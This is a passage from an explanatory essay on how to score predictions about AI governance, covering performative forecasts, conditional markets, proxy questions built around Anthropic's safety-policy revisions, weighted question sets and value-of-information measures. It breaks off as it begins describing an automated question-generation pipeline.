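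Process tracing looks for evidence of each step by which a policy is supposed to have worked. To show that SB 53 made a company delay a dangerous model, an investigator would check whether the company knew about the law before the delay, whether its safety team had found a problem, and whether managers discussed the law when they decided. Suppose she would find an internal memo attributing the delay to the law 30% of the time if the law caused the delay, and 1% of the time if it didn't. Finding the memo multiplies the odds that the law caused the delay by 30. Not finding it is much weaker evidence, because most such memos stay private, and multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71.

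Public statements are weaker evidence of why a company acted, because a company that opposed a law has a reason to blame it for unpopular decisions. If a company leaving California would publicly blame a law 60% of the time when the law was the cause and 30% of the time when it wasn't, a press release blaming the law only doubles the odds that it was the cause. Few places can serve as comparisons for AI laws, so the best evidence available is probably documents written before anyone had a reason to defend the decision.

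### Warnings that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Warnings about AI are usually meant to make the predicted outcome less likely.

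Suppose there is a 60% chance of a serious AI accident next year if nobody warns the government. For every 10 percentage points in the probability a trusted forecaster announces, the government takes precautions that reduce the chance by 5 percentage points. If she announces a probability of p, the actual chance is 0.6 − 0.5p.

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
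| 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

If she announces 60%, which is correct for a world without her warning, the chance falls to 30% and she seems to have exaggerated. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance it produces. *Performative Prediction* calls such a forecast performatively stable. If she started at 60% and each year announced the chance her last forecast had produced, she would say 30%, then 45%, then 37.5%, and approach 40%. The paper proves that repeated updating converges like this under certain conditions, including that the predictions don't affect the world too strongly.

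She scores better by announcing 40% than 60%, even though announcing 60% would make an accident 10 percentage points less likely. She would score very slightly better by announcing 42.5%, which the paper would call performatively optimal. The Brier score is proper when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with rain, but a forecaster who influences governments can improve her score by warning them less than she should.

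It would therefore be unfair to count every averted disaster as a failed prediction. But if "they listened to me" is always an acceptable answer, a warning can't fail, because a disaster would prove it right and the absence of one would prove that people had listened. Whoever uses this defence should have to support it, for example with evidence that:

- the warning was public before the decision and said what would happen if nobody acted
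- decision-makers cited the warning when they acted, and not only in later interviews
- the change followed soon after the warning, and nothing else explains it as well
- the action was strong enough to prevent the harm
- places that ignored the warning suffered some of the harm.

The opponents of SB 1047 can use this defence too, since they warned of an exodus before the governor vetoed the bill. Broadband Breakfast attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That figure appears in Encina Advisors' report, but Encina Advisors took it from a *Forbes* list that anyone could read. Newsom did not mention companies leaving, and his main objection was that the bill singled out large models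 and ignored how people would use them.

The opponents probably did influence the veto, but that would show only that their warning was effective, not whether companies would have left. The last two items on the list are relevant to that question, and no other state had passed a law like SB 1047 that could serve as a test.

A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by giving two probabilities in advance. She might put the chance of an accident at 60% if the government does nothing and at 20% if it requires outside testing. If it requires the testing and no accident follows, she scores 0.04 on the second forecast, and the grader discards the first without credit or penalty. She has still committed to an estimate of how much the testing would help.

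### Excuses for failed forecasts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock listed seven such defences from the political experts whose forecasts he had collected since the 1980s. Experts said that the conditions for their forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, or that only their timing was wrong. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for a failure to mean much, that they had made the right mistake by erring on the safer side, or that something unlikely had simply happened.

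Any of these defences can be true. Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had predicted that Canada would break up could fairly claim to have been almost right. Tetlock therefore compared how strongly experts endorsed the defences after failed forecasts and after successful ones, rather than trying to decide whether each defence was valid. Someone who believes that small accidents often change the course of history should also admit that some of her successes were nearly failures. Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed the defences much more strongly than those whose forecasts had succeeded, so experts as a group were not applying the defences evenly.

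Both sides of the debate over AI governance could use recent events in this way. The examples below are hypothetical defences. "Optimists" here are people who expected governments to respond well to AI risk.

| Defence | An optimist could say | A pessimist could say |
|---|---|---|
| It almost happened | California nearly passed a strong AI safety law in 2024, and only the governor's signature was missing | Congress nearly stopped states from regulating AI in 2025, since the House passed a ten-year moratorium |
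| I was off on timing | The EU will enforce its high-risk rules, but from December 2027 instead of August 2026 | The EU did start to retreat from its AI Act, but in 2026 instead of 2025 |
| An outside shock intervened | Biden's reporting rules would have survived if Trump had lost the election | Washington would have gone on ignoring AI risk if Anthropic had not built Mythos |

Forecasts from the time can help to check whether something "almost happened". Before Newsom's decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed a related market that gave the bill a 26% chance of becoming law. That is a substantial chance, but too low to justify the optimist's "nearly". The pessimist's claim about Congress is weaker, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

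The outside shocks are harder to judge. A US election was on the calendar, so the optimist should have allowed for either result. The date of Mythos was much less predictable, but a pessimist who expected AI to become dangerous should have expected some model to alarm the government eventually.

A scorer who accepts such defences should apply them to successes as well. If an optimist who predicted that SB 1047 would pass gets a quarter of the credit because the bill had a 26% chance, a pessimist who predicted its failure should get only three quarters. Adjusting neither score and using probabilities from the start is simpler. A forecaster who gave the bill a 26% chance gets a Brier score of 0.07 without any adjustment.

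### Counterfactuals in simulated worlds

IARPA, the agency behind Tetlock's tournaments, later tried to score counterfactual judgements directly. Its FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) used simulated worlds. Forecasters studied what had happened in a simulation and estimated what would have happened if some event or decision had been different. The organisers could then check the estimates by rerunning the simulation with that one change, which is impossible with real history.

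Rerunning a simulation also removes much of the luck from scoring. Suppose a war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 reruns after the change. A forecaster who said 40% was 10 points too high, and one who said 90% was 60 points too high. In the real world, where events happen only once, a war would have made the second forecaster look better.

Simulations can show which people and methods are good at counterfactual reasoning, because the right answer is known. It is much less certain that the same skill carries over to real governments. A simulation follows fixed rules that players can learn, whereas a forecaster who asks what would have happened under SB 1047 has to guess how Newsom's officials, Meta's lawyers and the courts would have behaved. FOCUS-style scores are probably most useful for ruling people out, since someone who misjudges counterfactuals in a simulation is unlikely to do better with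 real governments.

### Conditional prediction markets

A conditional market takes bets that count only if a stated condition comes true, and returns everyone's money if it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that governments choose policies by comparing such markets, adopting a policy if traders expect better results with it than without it.

Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* shows how this would work and what can go wrong. It combined two questions, whether the bill would become law and whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model openly. At one point the prices were as in the middle column:

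| Outcome | Market price | Example in which the law has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Llama 4 open | 4% | 5.4% |
| Law, Llama 4 not open | 4% | 5.1% |
| No law, Llama 4 open | 71% | 69.6% |
| No law, Llama 4 not open | 21% | 19.9% |

The prices imply that the probability of Meta releasing the model openly would be 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, if the bill became law, and 71/(71 + 21), or 77%, if it didn't. Rounding alone could move the 50% to anywhere between 44% and 56%. More importantly, the 27-point gap may have nothing to do with the law's effect on Meta's decision.

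The last column comes from an invented example in which the law has no effect on Meta. There is a 10% chance of a frightening AI incident before the governor decides. He has a 60% chance of signing the bill after an incident and a 5% chance otherwise. Meta has a 30% chance of releasing the model after an incident and an 80% chance otherwise, whatever the governor does. The resulting conditional probabilities of release are 51% with the law and 78% without it, almost the same as the market's. Traders would be right to bet at these prices, but a governor who wanted open models and vetoed the bill because of the prices would not have made the release more likely.

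Hanson replies that this bias arises when decision-makers act on information that traders lack. In the example, everyone would know by the day of the decision whether an incident had occurred. Traders would then put the chance of an open release at 30% if there had been an incident and 80% if there had not, whether or not the law passed, so the gap would disappear. Prices just before a decision are therefore better evidence of its effect than prices months earlier. Officials can reduce the remaining bias by publishing what they know or letting their advisers trade.

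Another reply is to make some decisions at random. If a government committed to deciding 5% of cases by lottery and counted only the bets on those cases, nothing could influence both the decision and the outcome, and the prices would estimate the policy's effect. But 95% of the bets would be cancelled, so traders would need stakes twenty times as large for the same expected reward. A company could perhaps do this when choosing between two safety tests, but a governor is unlikely to sign or veto a major bill by lottery.

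Traders also have little reason to correct a conditional price when the condition will probably not be met. The market gave SB 1047 only an 8% chance of becoming law, so anyone who traded to correct the 50% estimate could expect a 92% chance of a refund. Conditional trees, which link many such questions, have the same weakness on their unlikely branches. Meta released Llama 4 openly in April 2025, which fits the 77% estimate, but no later event can show whether the 50% estimate was right.

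## Rewriting a claim as a question that can be resolved

Scorers can often make a vague prediction possible to score by writing a proxy question, a precise question that stands in for a broader claim. Suppose a commentator wrote in January 2025 that AI companies will drop their safety commitments under competitive pressure. Her article was about the safety frameworks in which large AI companies say what they will do if their models become dangerous. Whether her prediction has come true depends heavily on how scorers rewrite it as a question.

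### From the claim to the question

Steps 3 to 7 below draw mainly on Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*.

1. Quote the claim in context. The commentator was writing about published frameworks, so a chief executive's remark in an interview would not be a commitment in her sense. If she had added "unless governments step in", the question would need that condition too.
2. List the rival readings. "AI companies" could mean one company, most of them or all of them. "Drop" could mean deleting a promise, weakening it or ignoring it. "Under competitive pressure" could mean because of competitors, or just at a time of intense competition. These choices alone give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 readings.
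3. Choose the actor and the act. The actors here are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the act is publishing a new version of a framework. In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus warns against outcomes that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague ones. A change in an official document is therefore a better test than an executive's admission that safety has slipped.
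4. Set a threshold. Companies revise their frameworks often, and many revisions are trivial. The commentator was presumably worried about promises that could hold a company back, so the question counts only promises not to train or release a model until certain safeguards are in place. One company is enough here, but if she meant most companies, the question should require two of the three.
5. Name the sources. The old and new frameworks are the obvious ones, and Anthropic keeps a public list of its versions. The question should also allow archived copies in case a company deletes an old version. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and comparing two long policies already strains that limit.
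6. Set the dates. Metaculus wants absolute dates, because readers may not know years later what "within two years" referred to. The start date matters as well as the deadline. Metaculus once had a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so, which the question's author didn't know, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.
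7. Say what happens in unclear cases. A company might add an exception to a promise or move it to another document. One workable rule is that a promise is weaker if the old text would have stopped the company in some situation where the new text would not. For cases that no rule covers, Metaculus has two ways to cancel a question without scoring it. It resolves a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them.
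8. Ask the commentator whether the question is fair, and how likely she thinks a yes is. She might reply that she meant companies would ignore their promises, not rewrite them, in which case the question needs a different act. If she rejects every version, that is worth publishing as well.

The result might read:

> Between 1 February 2025 and 31 December 2026, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI publish a version of its safety framework that removes or weakens a promise not to train or release a model until specified safeguards are in place?

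The rule from step 7 would go in the fine print. The question leaves out competitive pressure because that needs its own evidence. The title must also leave it out, since Metaculus requires a title to cover exactly what the resolution criteria cover.

### The LessWrong questions

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong describes an attempt to write questions of this kind about AI companies and US law. To test how trustworthy the companies were, the author first wanted to ask whether they would break explicit promises in their safety frameworks. This failed because many of the promises weren't explicit. Google DeepMind's framework described safeguards that it "may" apply, so the company wouldn't break its word by applying none of them. OpenAI said that if a model reached its critical risk level, it would "focus our efforts" on solving the safety problems, but this didn't specify what it would do.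 Anthropic promised security that would make outsiders "unlikely" to steal a model, but the author couldn't tell whether this meant a chance below 50%, or who was supposed to estimate it.

Some promises were precise enough to break, so the author tried again with a stricter definition. A commitment had to follow the words "will", "shall" or "commit to", and the framework had to treat it as a condition for further development, deployment or key security. A company reneges on such a commitment in either of two ways:

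- it formally retracts or weakens the commitment, which a reader can verify by comparing documents
- it fails to carry the commitment out, according to credible evidence from the company, the press, a government or an auditor.

In doubtful cases the company gets the most lenient reading. Anthropic, for example, would count as reneging on its "unlikely" promise only if its leaders thought theft was not unlikely and the company then made no attempt to improve security. This makes a "yes" resolution hard to dispute, but the company could avoid one with a token effort.

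The full question has a condition that may be impossible to check. It applies only if, by the end of 2026, one of the three companies has developed a model that would reach OpenAI's critical threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "if tested". Nobody has to run the test, so the answer may depend on what a test would have shown. The question is still open because the deadline for reneging is the end of 2027, but anyone can apply its definition of reneging to a policy that has already changed.

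### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

The best test so far is Anthropic's rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, and version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic commits not to train or deploy them | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
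| Security against theft by states | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause, but this example fits the LessWrong definition awkwardly. The old policy's most explicit promise to pause training used the word "will", but it concerned only the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic had since met and still promises to maintain. The broader pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models used the noun "commitment" rather than the verb "commit to". A reader required to be as lenient as possible could excuse Anthropic on both counts.

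A less famous promise is a clearer case. The old policy said that once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company "will develop an affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. This promise uses the right verb, and Anthropic listed it among the safeguards required at that level. Version 3.0 recommends a similar argument to the whole industry, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing one. The new reports on overall risk may contain some of the same analysis, but they don't have to show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic therefore reneged under the first half of the definition. Judging the second half would require evidence of what Anthropic did, which the two texts can't provide.

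The promise in version 3.0 is weaker than the old one, even if the old one was always conditional, as Anthropic's defenders could argue. They could point to a footnote in version 2.2, which said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. To apply the rule from step 7, suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, lacks adequate safeguards and can't tell how close its competitors are. The old exception would not apply, because nobody had shown that a competitor was about to pass the threshold, so Anthropic would have had to wait. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors near the frontier have strong safeguards. Without either, it could go ahead.

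Other reasonable wordings lead to different verdicts:

| Wording of the act | Does version 3.0 count? |
|---|---|
| A company abandons its safety framework | No, Anthropic replaced it |
| A company lowers safeguards it already has | No, according to Williams and Freund |
| A company formally weakens a commitment | Yes |
| A company releases a model that its old policy would have blocked | The texts can't settle this |
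| Most companies with a framework weaken a commitment | One company is not enough |

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, so a question about most companies would need seven of twelve.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

The commentator also said why companies would drop their commitments. Version 3.0 attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic thinks the world could end up less safe. This sounds like competitive pressure, but the policy adds that the situation "has not yet arisen".

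Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by others, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, citing a RAND report which found that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". An impossible safeguard would be a problem even for a company with no competitors, but that company could wait until the safeguard became possible.

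The verdict on pressure depends on what a scorer accepts as evidence. If the company only has to name competitors in its official explanation, the answer is yes. If a competitor must already have gained an advantage by ignoring safety, the answer is no by Anthropic's own account. If Anthropic must have been willing to keep the commitment in a world without competitors, the question can't be resolved, because nobody can observe that world. The first test is the easiest to apply and the weakest, because a company looks better blaming a race than admitting that a promise was too burdensome. As in the SB 53 example, internal documents from before the decision would be better evidence.

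The claim asserts both an event and a motive, so a scorer should grade the weakening on its own and report the evidence about pressure separately.

### The Trust's appointments

The LessWrong post also had a question with a much earlier deadline about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. For the question to resolve as yes, the Trust had to have appointed all the directors it was allowed to by the end of 2025. Two board members had to have technical expertise in AI safety or security, at least one of them in safety, and there had to be no credible reports that employees didn't know when the board could and should fire the chief executive for safety reasons.

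The answer is no. The board had five members at the end of 2025, and the Trust had appointed two of them. Anthropic names the two as Jay Kreps, who co-founded a data software company, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board of directors* (2025) reports that the Trust chose Hastings in May 2025. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. The post didn't specify how many directors the Trust was allowed to appoint, which is a flaw, but two is too few if the limit was a majority.

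Neither Kreps nor Hastings is known for technical work on AI safety. The wording may allow other directors to count as experts, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has done AI safety research. Counting him would help meet the second condition but not the first.

The clause about credible reports doesn't affect this result, because the Trust had already failed to meet the other conditions. If it had met them, the answer would have been yes unless a credible report appeared, so a single leak could have changed it to no. But the absence of a report is very weak evidence that employees understood the rules. Suppose there was a 50% chance that they didn't, and in that case a 10% chance that a credible report would appear. Assuming no false reports, the clause would be satisfied 95% of the time, and this would raise the probability that employees understood the rules only from 50% to about 53%.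 It would be better to ask whether Anthropic had published the circumstances in which the board can dismiss the chief executive. Anyone could check that, though employees might still not have read them.

### Right answers to the wrong question

The main objection to rewriting claims in this way is that a precise question may measure something the speaker did not mean. A prediction could then be scored as correct when the speaker's intended claim was wrong, or as incorrect when it was right.

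A question can resolve yes even if the company hasn't done what the speaker feared. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time allowed before accumulated improvements to a model triggered a new round of thorough tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had left teams too little time for more comprehensive testing. If that was true, the weaker promise may have produced better tests, but a question about "any weakened commitment" would still resolve yes. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common ways questions fail to capture the uncertainty their writers cared about, and routine revisions are a good example. Anthropic revised its policy four times between October 2024 and February 2026, and each revision loosened at least one earlier rule.

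A company can also do what the speaker feared without meeting the criteria. Version 3.0 introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic abandoned one of these goals in 2027 because a competitor was ahead, the commentator would reasonably feel vindicated, but it would not count under the LessWrong definition because a goal is not a commitment. Turning commitments into goals therefore reduces the number of commitments a company could later break.

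Extra precision can make this second problem worse. Another LessWrong question was whether US law would require independent testing of powerful models by the end of 2028. Its definition of independence rules out auditors who have been friends with the company's managers for more than a year. Taken literally, this means Congress could pass the intended law and the question could still resolve no because one auditor had been friends with a manager for over a year.

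One reply to the objection is that a proxy doesn't have to mean the same as the claim. It only has to be more likely to resolve yes if the claim is true. Suppose a scorer estimates these probabilities for two possible proxies:

| Proxy | Chance of yes if the claim is true | Chance of yes if it is false | A yes multiplies the odds of the claim by | A no multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company weakens any commitment | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
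| A company weakens a promise not to train or release | 70% | 10% | 7 | 0.33 |

A yes to the first question is almost no evidence for the claim, because companies revise their policies whether or not competition is driving them. The second question is narrower and would miss some of the behaviour the commentator had in mind, but a yes to it is much better evidence. The numbers are guesses, but to write them down the scorer has to state how closely the question follows the claim.

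Another option is to let a judge apply the spirit of the question. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can, because careful forecasters could otherwise lose points for reading the same question differently. For its most important questions, it sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, one or more named people who decide how the question resolves. This allows broader wording, but forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion as well as the event.

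The objection is strongest when the scorer writes a proxy question without consulting the speaker and then declares her wrong. It is much weaker if she accepted the question beforehand. She can still say that the question missed her point, but she will have to explain why she didn't notice earlier.

### A disputed minerals deal

Even a question about a well-known event with a short deadline can end in a dispute. In March 2025, Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, had a question on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's minerals deal before April. It resolved yes in late March, although the two governments had not signed anything. Holders of the crypto token UMA vote on disputed Polymarket questions, and traders accused a large holder of swinging this vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its clarification of the rules, but it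 gave no refunds. The United States and Ukraine signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

The word "agree" caused part of the trouble, because Ukraine's president had already said he was ready to sign. A question about signatures would have been harder to misread. But better wording can't do much if the people who decide the outcome have a financial stake in it, so the choice of resolver matters too. Metaculus lets only its own administrators, not question authors, resolve public questions.

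### Writing the question afterwards

Most old predictions about AI governance had no resolution criteria, so scorers have to write the questions when they already know the outcome, which gives them a great deal of control over the verdict. Someone writing about Anthropic in October 2026 knows that a question about whether it weakened its commitments will resolve yes and that a question about whether it lowered existing safeguards will resolve no. Even an honest critic will tend to find the first question more natural, and an honest defender the second. The question drafted earlier for the commentator's claim has the same weakness, because a writer who knew about version 3.0 could easily have chosen its threshold to fit the outcome.

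The LessWrong definition is better evidence on this point because its author wrote it before version 3.0 existed and couldn't have adjusted it to produce a yes. Before writing a new question, scorers should therefore look for a suitable one from the time of the prediction. Such a question may also come with forecasts that people made before they knew the answer, which nobody can collect afterwards.

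If no such question exists, scorers can give the quoted claim to someone who hasn't followed the subject and ask them to write resolution criteria using only documents from before the outcome. Finding such a person is hard for famous events but quite easy for a revision of a company's policy. Scorers can also publish the verdict under every reasonable reading, as in the table of wordings above, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the reading chosen.

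The original speaker also knows the outcome by then, so her opinion of the question is less reliable than it would have been in advance. One way to get a more honest answer is to show her several real and invented changes to companies' policies, with the companies' names removed, and ask which would count as dropping a commitment. She may recognise Anthropic's, but she will have to apply the same standard to the others.

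Metaculus demands stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. Forecasters who have just lost points have an obvious reason to look for ambiguity in the wording. The rule can be unfair when an event exposes a gap that nobody could have foreseen, but without it losing forecasters could too easily contest the result.

Finally, a scorer can test a question on cases she hasn't looked up. If she wrote it with Anthropic in mind, she can finalize the wording and then apply it to the other 11 companies with safety frameworks. She may still have worded it to get a yes for Anthropic, but she couldn't have aimed for a particular answer for companies whose revisions she had never read.

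## Sets of questions and automated resolution

One precise question isn't enough to score the claim that governments will take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Governments can show this by passing laws, enforcing them, spending money, hiring experts or signing agreements, and they often do some of these things without the others. A scorer who asks only whether a law exists will count a law that nobody enforces as a success, and will miss a government that spends heavily on testing without passing a law. The scorer therefore needs several questions and a rule for combining the answers.

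### Six questions for one claim

Suppose she writes six questions at the end of 2026 that all resolve on 31 December 2028. Each would also need detailed resolution criteria. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Invented answer | Weight if effort matters most | Weight if control matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a US federal law in force that requires developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before release? | Yes | 15% | 15% |
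| Since the start of 2027, has the US or the EU fined a developer or blocked a model for breaking an AI safety rule? | No | 10% | 30% |
| Have the US and the UK at least doubled their 2026 spending on research into catastrophic AI risk? | Yes | 25% | 5% |
| Do the state institutes that test AI models in the US and the UK employ at least twice as many technical staff as in 2026? | Yes | 25% | 10% |
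| Have the US and China signed an agreement that commits both to reducing catastrophic AI risk? | Yes | 15% | 10% |
| Is an international agreement in force that lets inspectors check what developers are training? | No | 10% | 30% |
| Weight on questions that resolved yes | | 80% | 40% |

The first set of weights suits someone who thinks governments show seriousness by putting money, people and diplomacy into a problem. The second suits someone who thinks budgets and signatures require little commitment, and that a serious government will stop a company from doing something. Both views are reasonable. If the claim counts as true when questions carrying at least half of the weight resolve yes, it is true with the first set and false with the second.

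The weights can also change who looks like the better forecaster. Suppose an optimist gave each of the six events an 80% chance and a pessimist gave each 20%. With the first set of weights, the optimist's weighted Brier score is 0.16 and the pessimist's is 0.52. With the second set, the optimist gets 0.40 and the pessimist 0.28.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the score then depends on how the scorer divides the subject into questions. Four of the six questions resolve yes, which gives a score of 67%. If she split the staffing question into one for each country and both resolved yes, the score would rise to 71%. If she instead split the enforcement question into one about fines and one about blocked models, both of which resolve no, it would fall to 57%.

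Someone who already knows the answers can choose weights that give almost any result. Even if each question must count for between 5% and 35% of the total, the score for these six answers can range from 30% to 90%. The scorer should therefore publish the questions, the weights and the pass mark before anyone knows the outcomes. For an old claim, she can ask people who don't know the answers to set the weights, and she should report the six answers separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

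### CSET's indicators

Choosing the questions is harder than weighting them. Philip Tetlock and two colleagues complained that questions precise enough to resolve cannot be big ones, and Tetlock proposed asking clusters of small questions that together bear on a big one. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described a simplified version of this method that they were trying out at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

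They began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether US-China tensions had risen and whether the AI industry was booming. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions had eased and the industry was flourishing with a remote, global workforce. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions had risen, the economy had weakened and AI companies relied more on defence money. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions had risen but the industry was still growing. They left out the fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, after experts told them it was unlikely.

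They then broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable indicators for each trend. The indicators for tensions were trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. A crowd drawn from about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted each indicator. Page and colleagues then calculated the "trend departure", which is the difference between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data, divided by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or 0.9, in the direction of more tension.

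The departures for the four indicators of tension were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, with an unweighted average of 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth raised the average to 0.8. The choice of weights matters little here because none of the indicators pointed towards less tension. Weights can reverse a conclusion only when indicators point in opposite directions, as the invented answers about governments did.

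The trends for the scenarios as a whole did disagree, and Page and colleagues declined to average them, warning that this would magnify any mistakes in choosing and weighting the indicators. Their own figures show that they were right to be careful. They read the forecasts as pointing away from "Virtually Integrated". But one trend, the growth of remote work, had a departure of 5.2, while all the others were between −0.3 and 0.6. A simple average of each scenario's trends, counted as negative where they point away from it, gives these results:

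| Scenario | With remote work | Without remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually Integrated | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Domestic & Securitized | −0.86 | 0.23 |

A single indicator, the number of remote jobs for software engineers in the year of the pandemic, would have moved "Virtually Integrated" from last place to first. ("Tense Economic-Security Balance" stays the same because remote work was not one of its trends.)

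The method suits claims about a general direction, because nobody has to define "tension" exactly. But the indicators measure only whether the crowd expects a change from the trend, so the method also depends on the crowd being accurate. The crowd did better than the projections at first, according to CSET's *crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*. However, some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the data. CSET later tried using crowd forecasts in a debate among experts and policymakers.

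### Conditional trees and the value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to choose questions by how much their answers would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this estimate, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already occurred. Linking such events to the final outcome produces a conditional tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions and promised $1,000 to interviewees whose questions ranked among the most valuable.

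A question is valuable in this sense if its answer would, on average, remove a lot of uncertainty about the final outcome. If p is the probability of that outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty is its entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. Let c be the probability of a yes to the question, p₁ the probability of the final outcome after a yes, and p₀ its probability after a no. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy:

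VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Dividing this by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and considers three events that might happen by 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance if it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
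| A serious AI accident leads to no new law | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| An AI system seizes control of nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Another country opens an AI safety institute | 50% | 9% | 11% | 0.2% |

The nuclear event would change her mind most if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, so she can expect to learn little from asking about it. The question about the institute could easily resolve either way, but neither answer would change her mind much. A scorer who wants to know whether governments are reducing the risk should start with the first question, even if the third is easier to resolve.

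Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, rated the questions from the interviews. Seven of the eight also rated popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites. McCaslin and colleagues found that, among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The best question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.13% for a popular question about restrictions on computing power.

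The ninefold result is encouraging but weak. With so few forecasters, one person with unusual opinions can change an average greatly. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the researchers asked for informative ones and then used quick forecasts to narrow down the 75, but chose the existing questions for their popularity. Nobody can check whether the answers will change people's minds as much as they expect until the first comparison questions resolve in 2030. Some forecasters also initially gave impossible answers, rating extinction together with another event as more likely than extinction overall.

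The ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. Experts worried about AI thought that learning whether anyone had built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical of the risk, put the figure at 0.4%. A scorer who used these ratings as weights would therefore reintroduce the disagreement she was trying to settle. *Conditional Trees* offers a second measure, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. This measure is probably better for choosing questions to compare optimists with pessimists.

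Conditional trees also need a final outcome clear enough for forecasters to give it a probability. Human extinction by 2100 is clear enough, but "governments take the risk seriously" is not. CSET's method can start from a vague idea, but unlike a conditional tree, it can't measure how much each question matters. For the claim about governments, a scorer could use CSET's method to list candidate questions, then use a tree to find which are most informative about a clearer outcome, such as whether an AI accident will kill a thousand people by 2040.

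### FutureSearch's pipeline

Both methods take a lot of work, and language models can now do much of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system at the company FutureSearch that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. It works in five steps:

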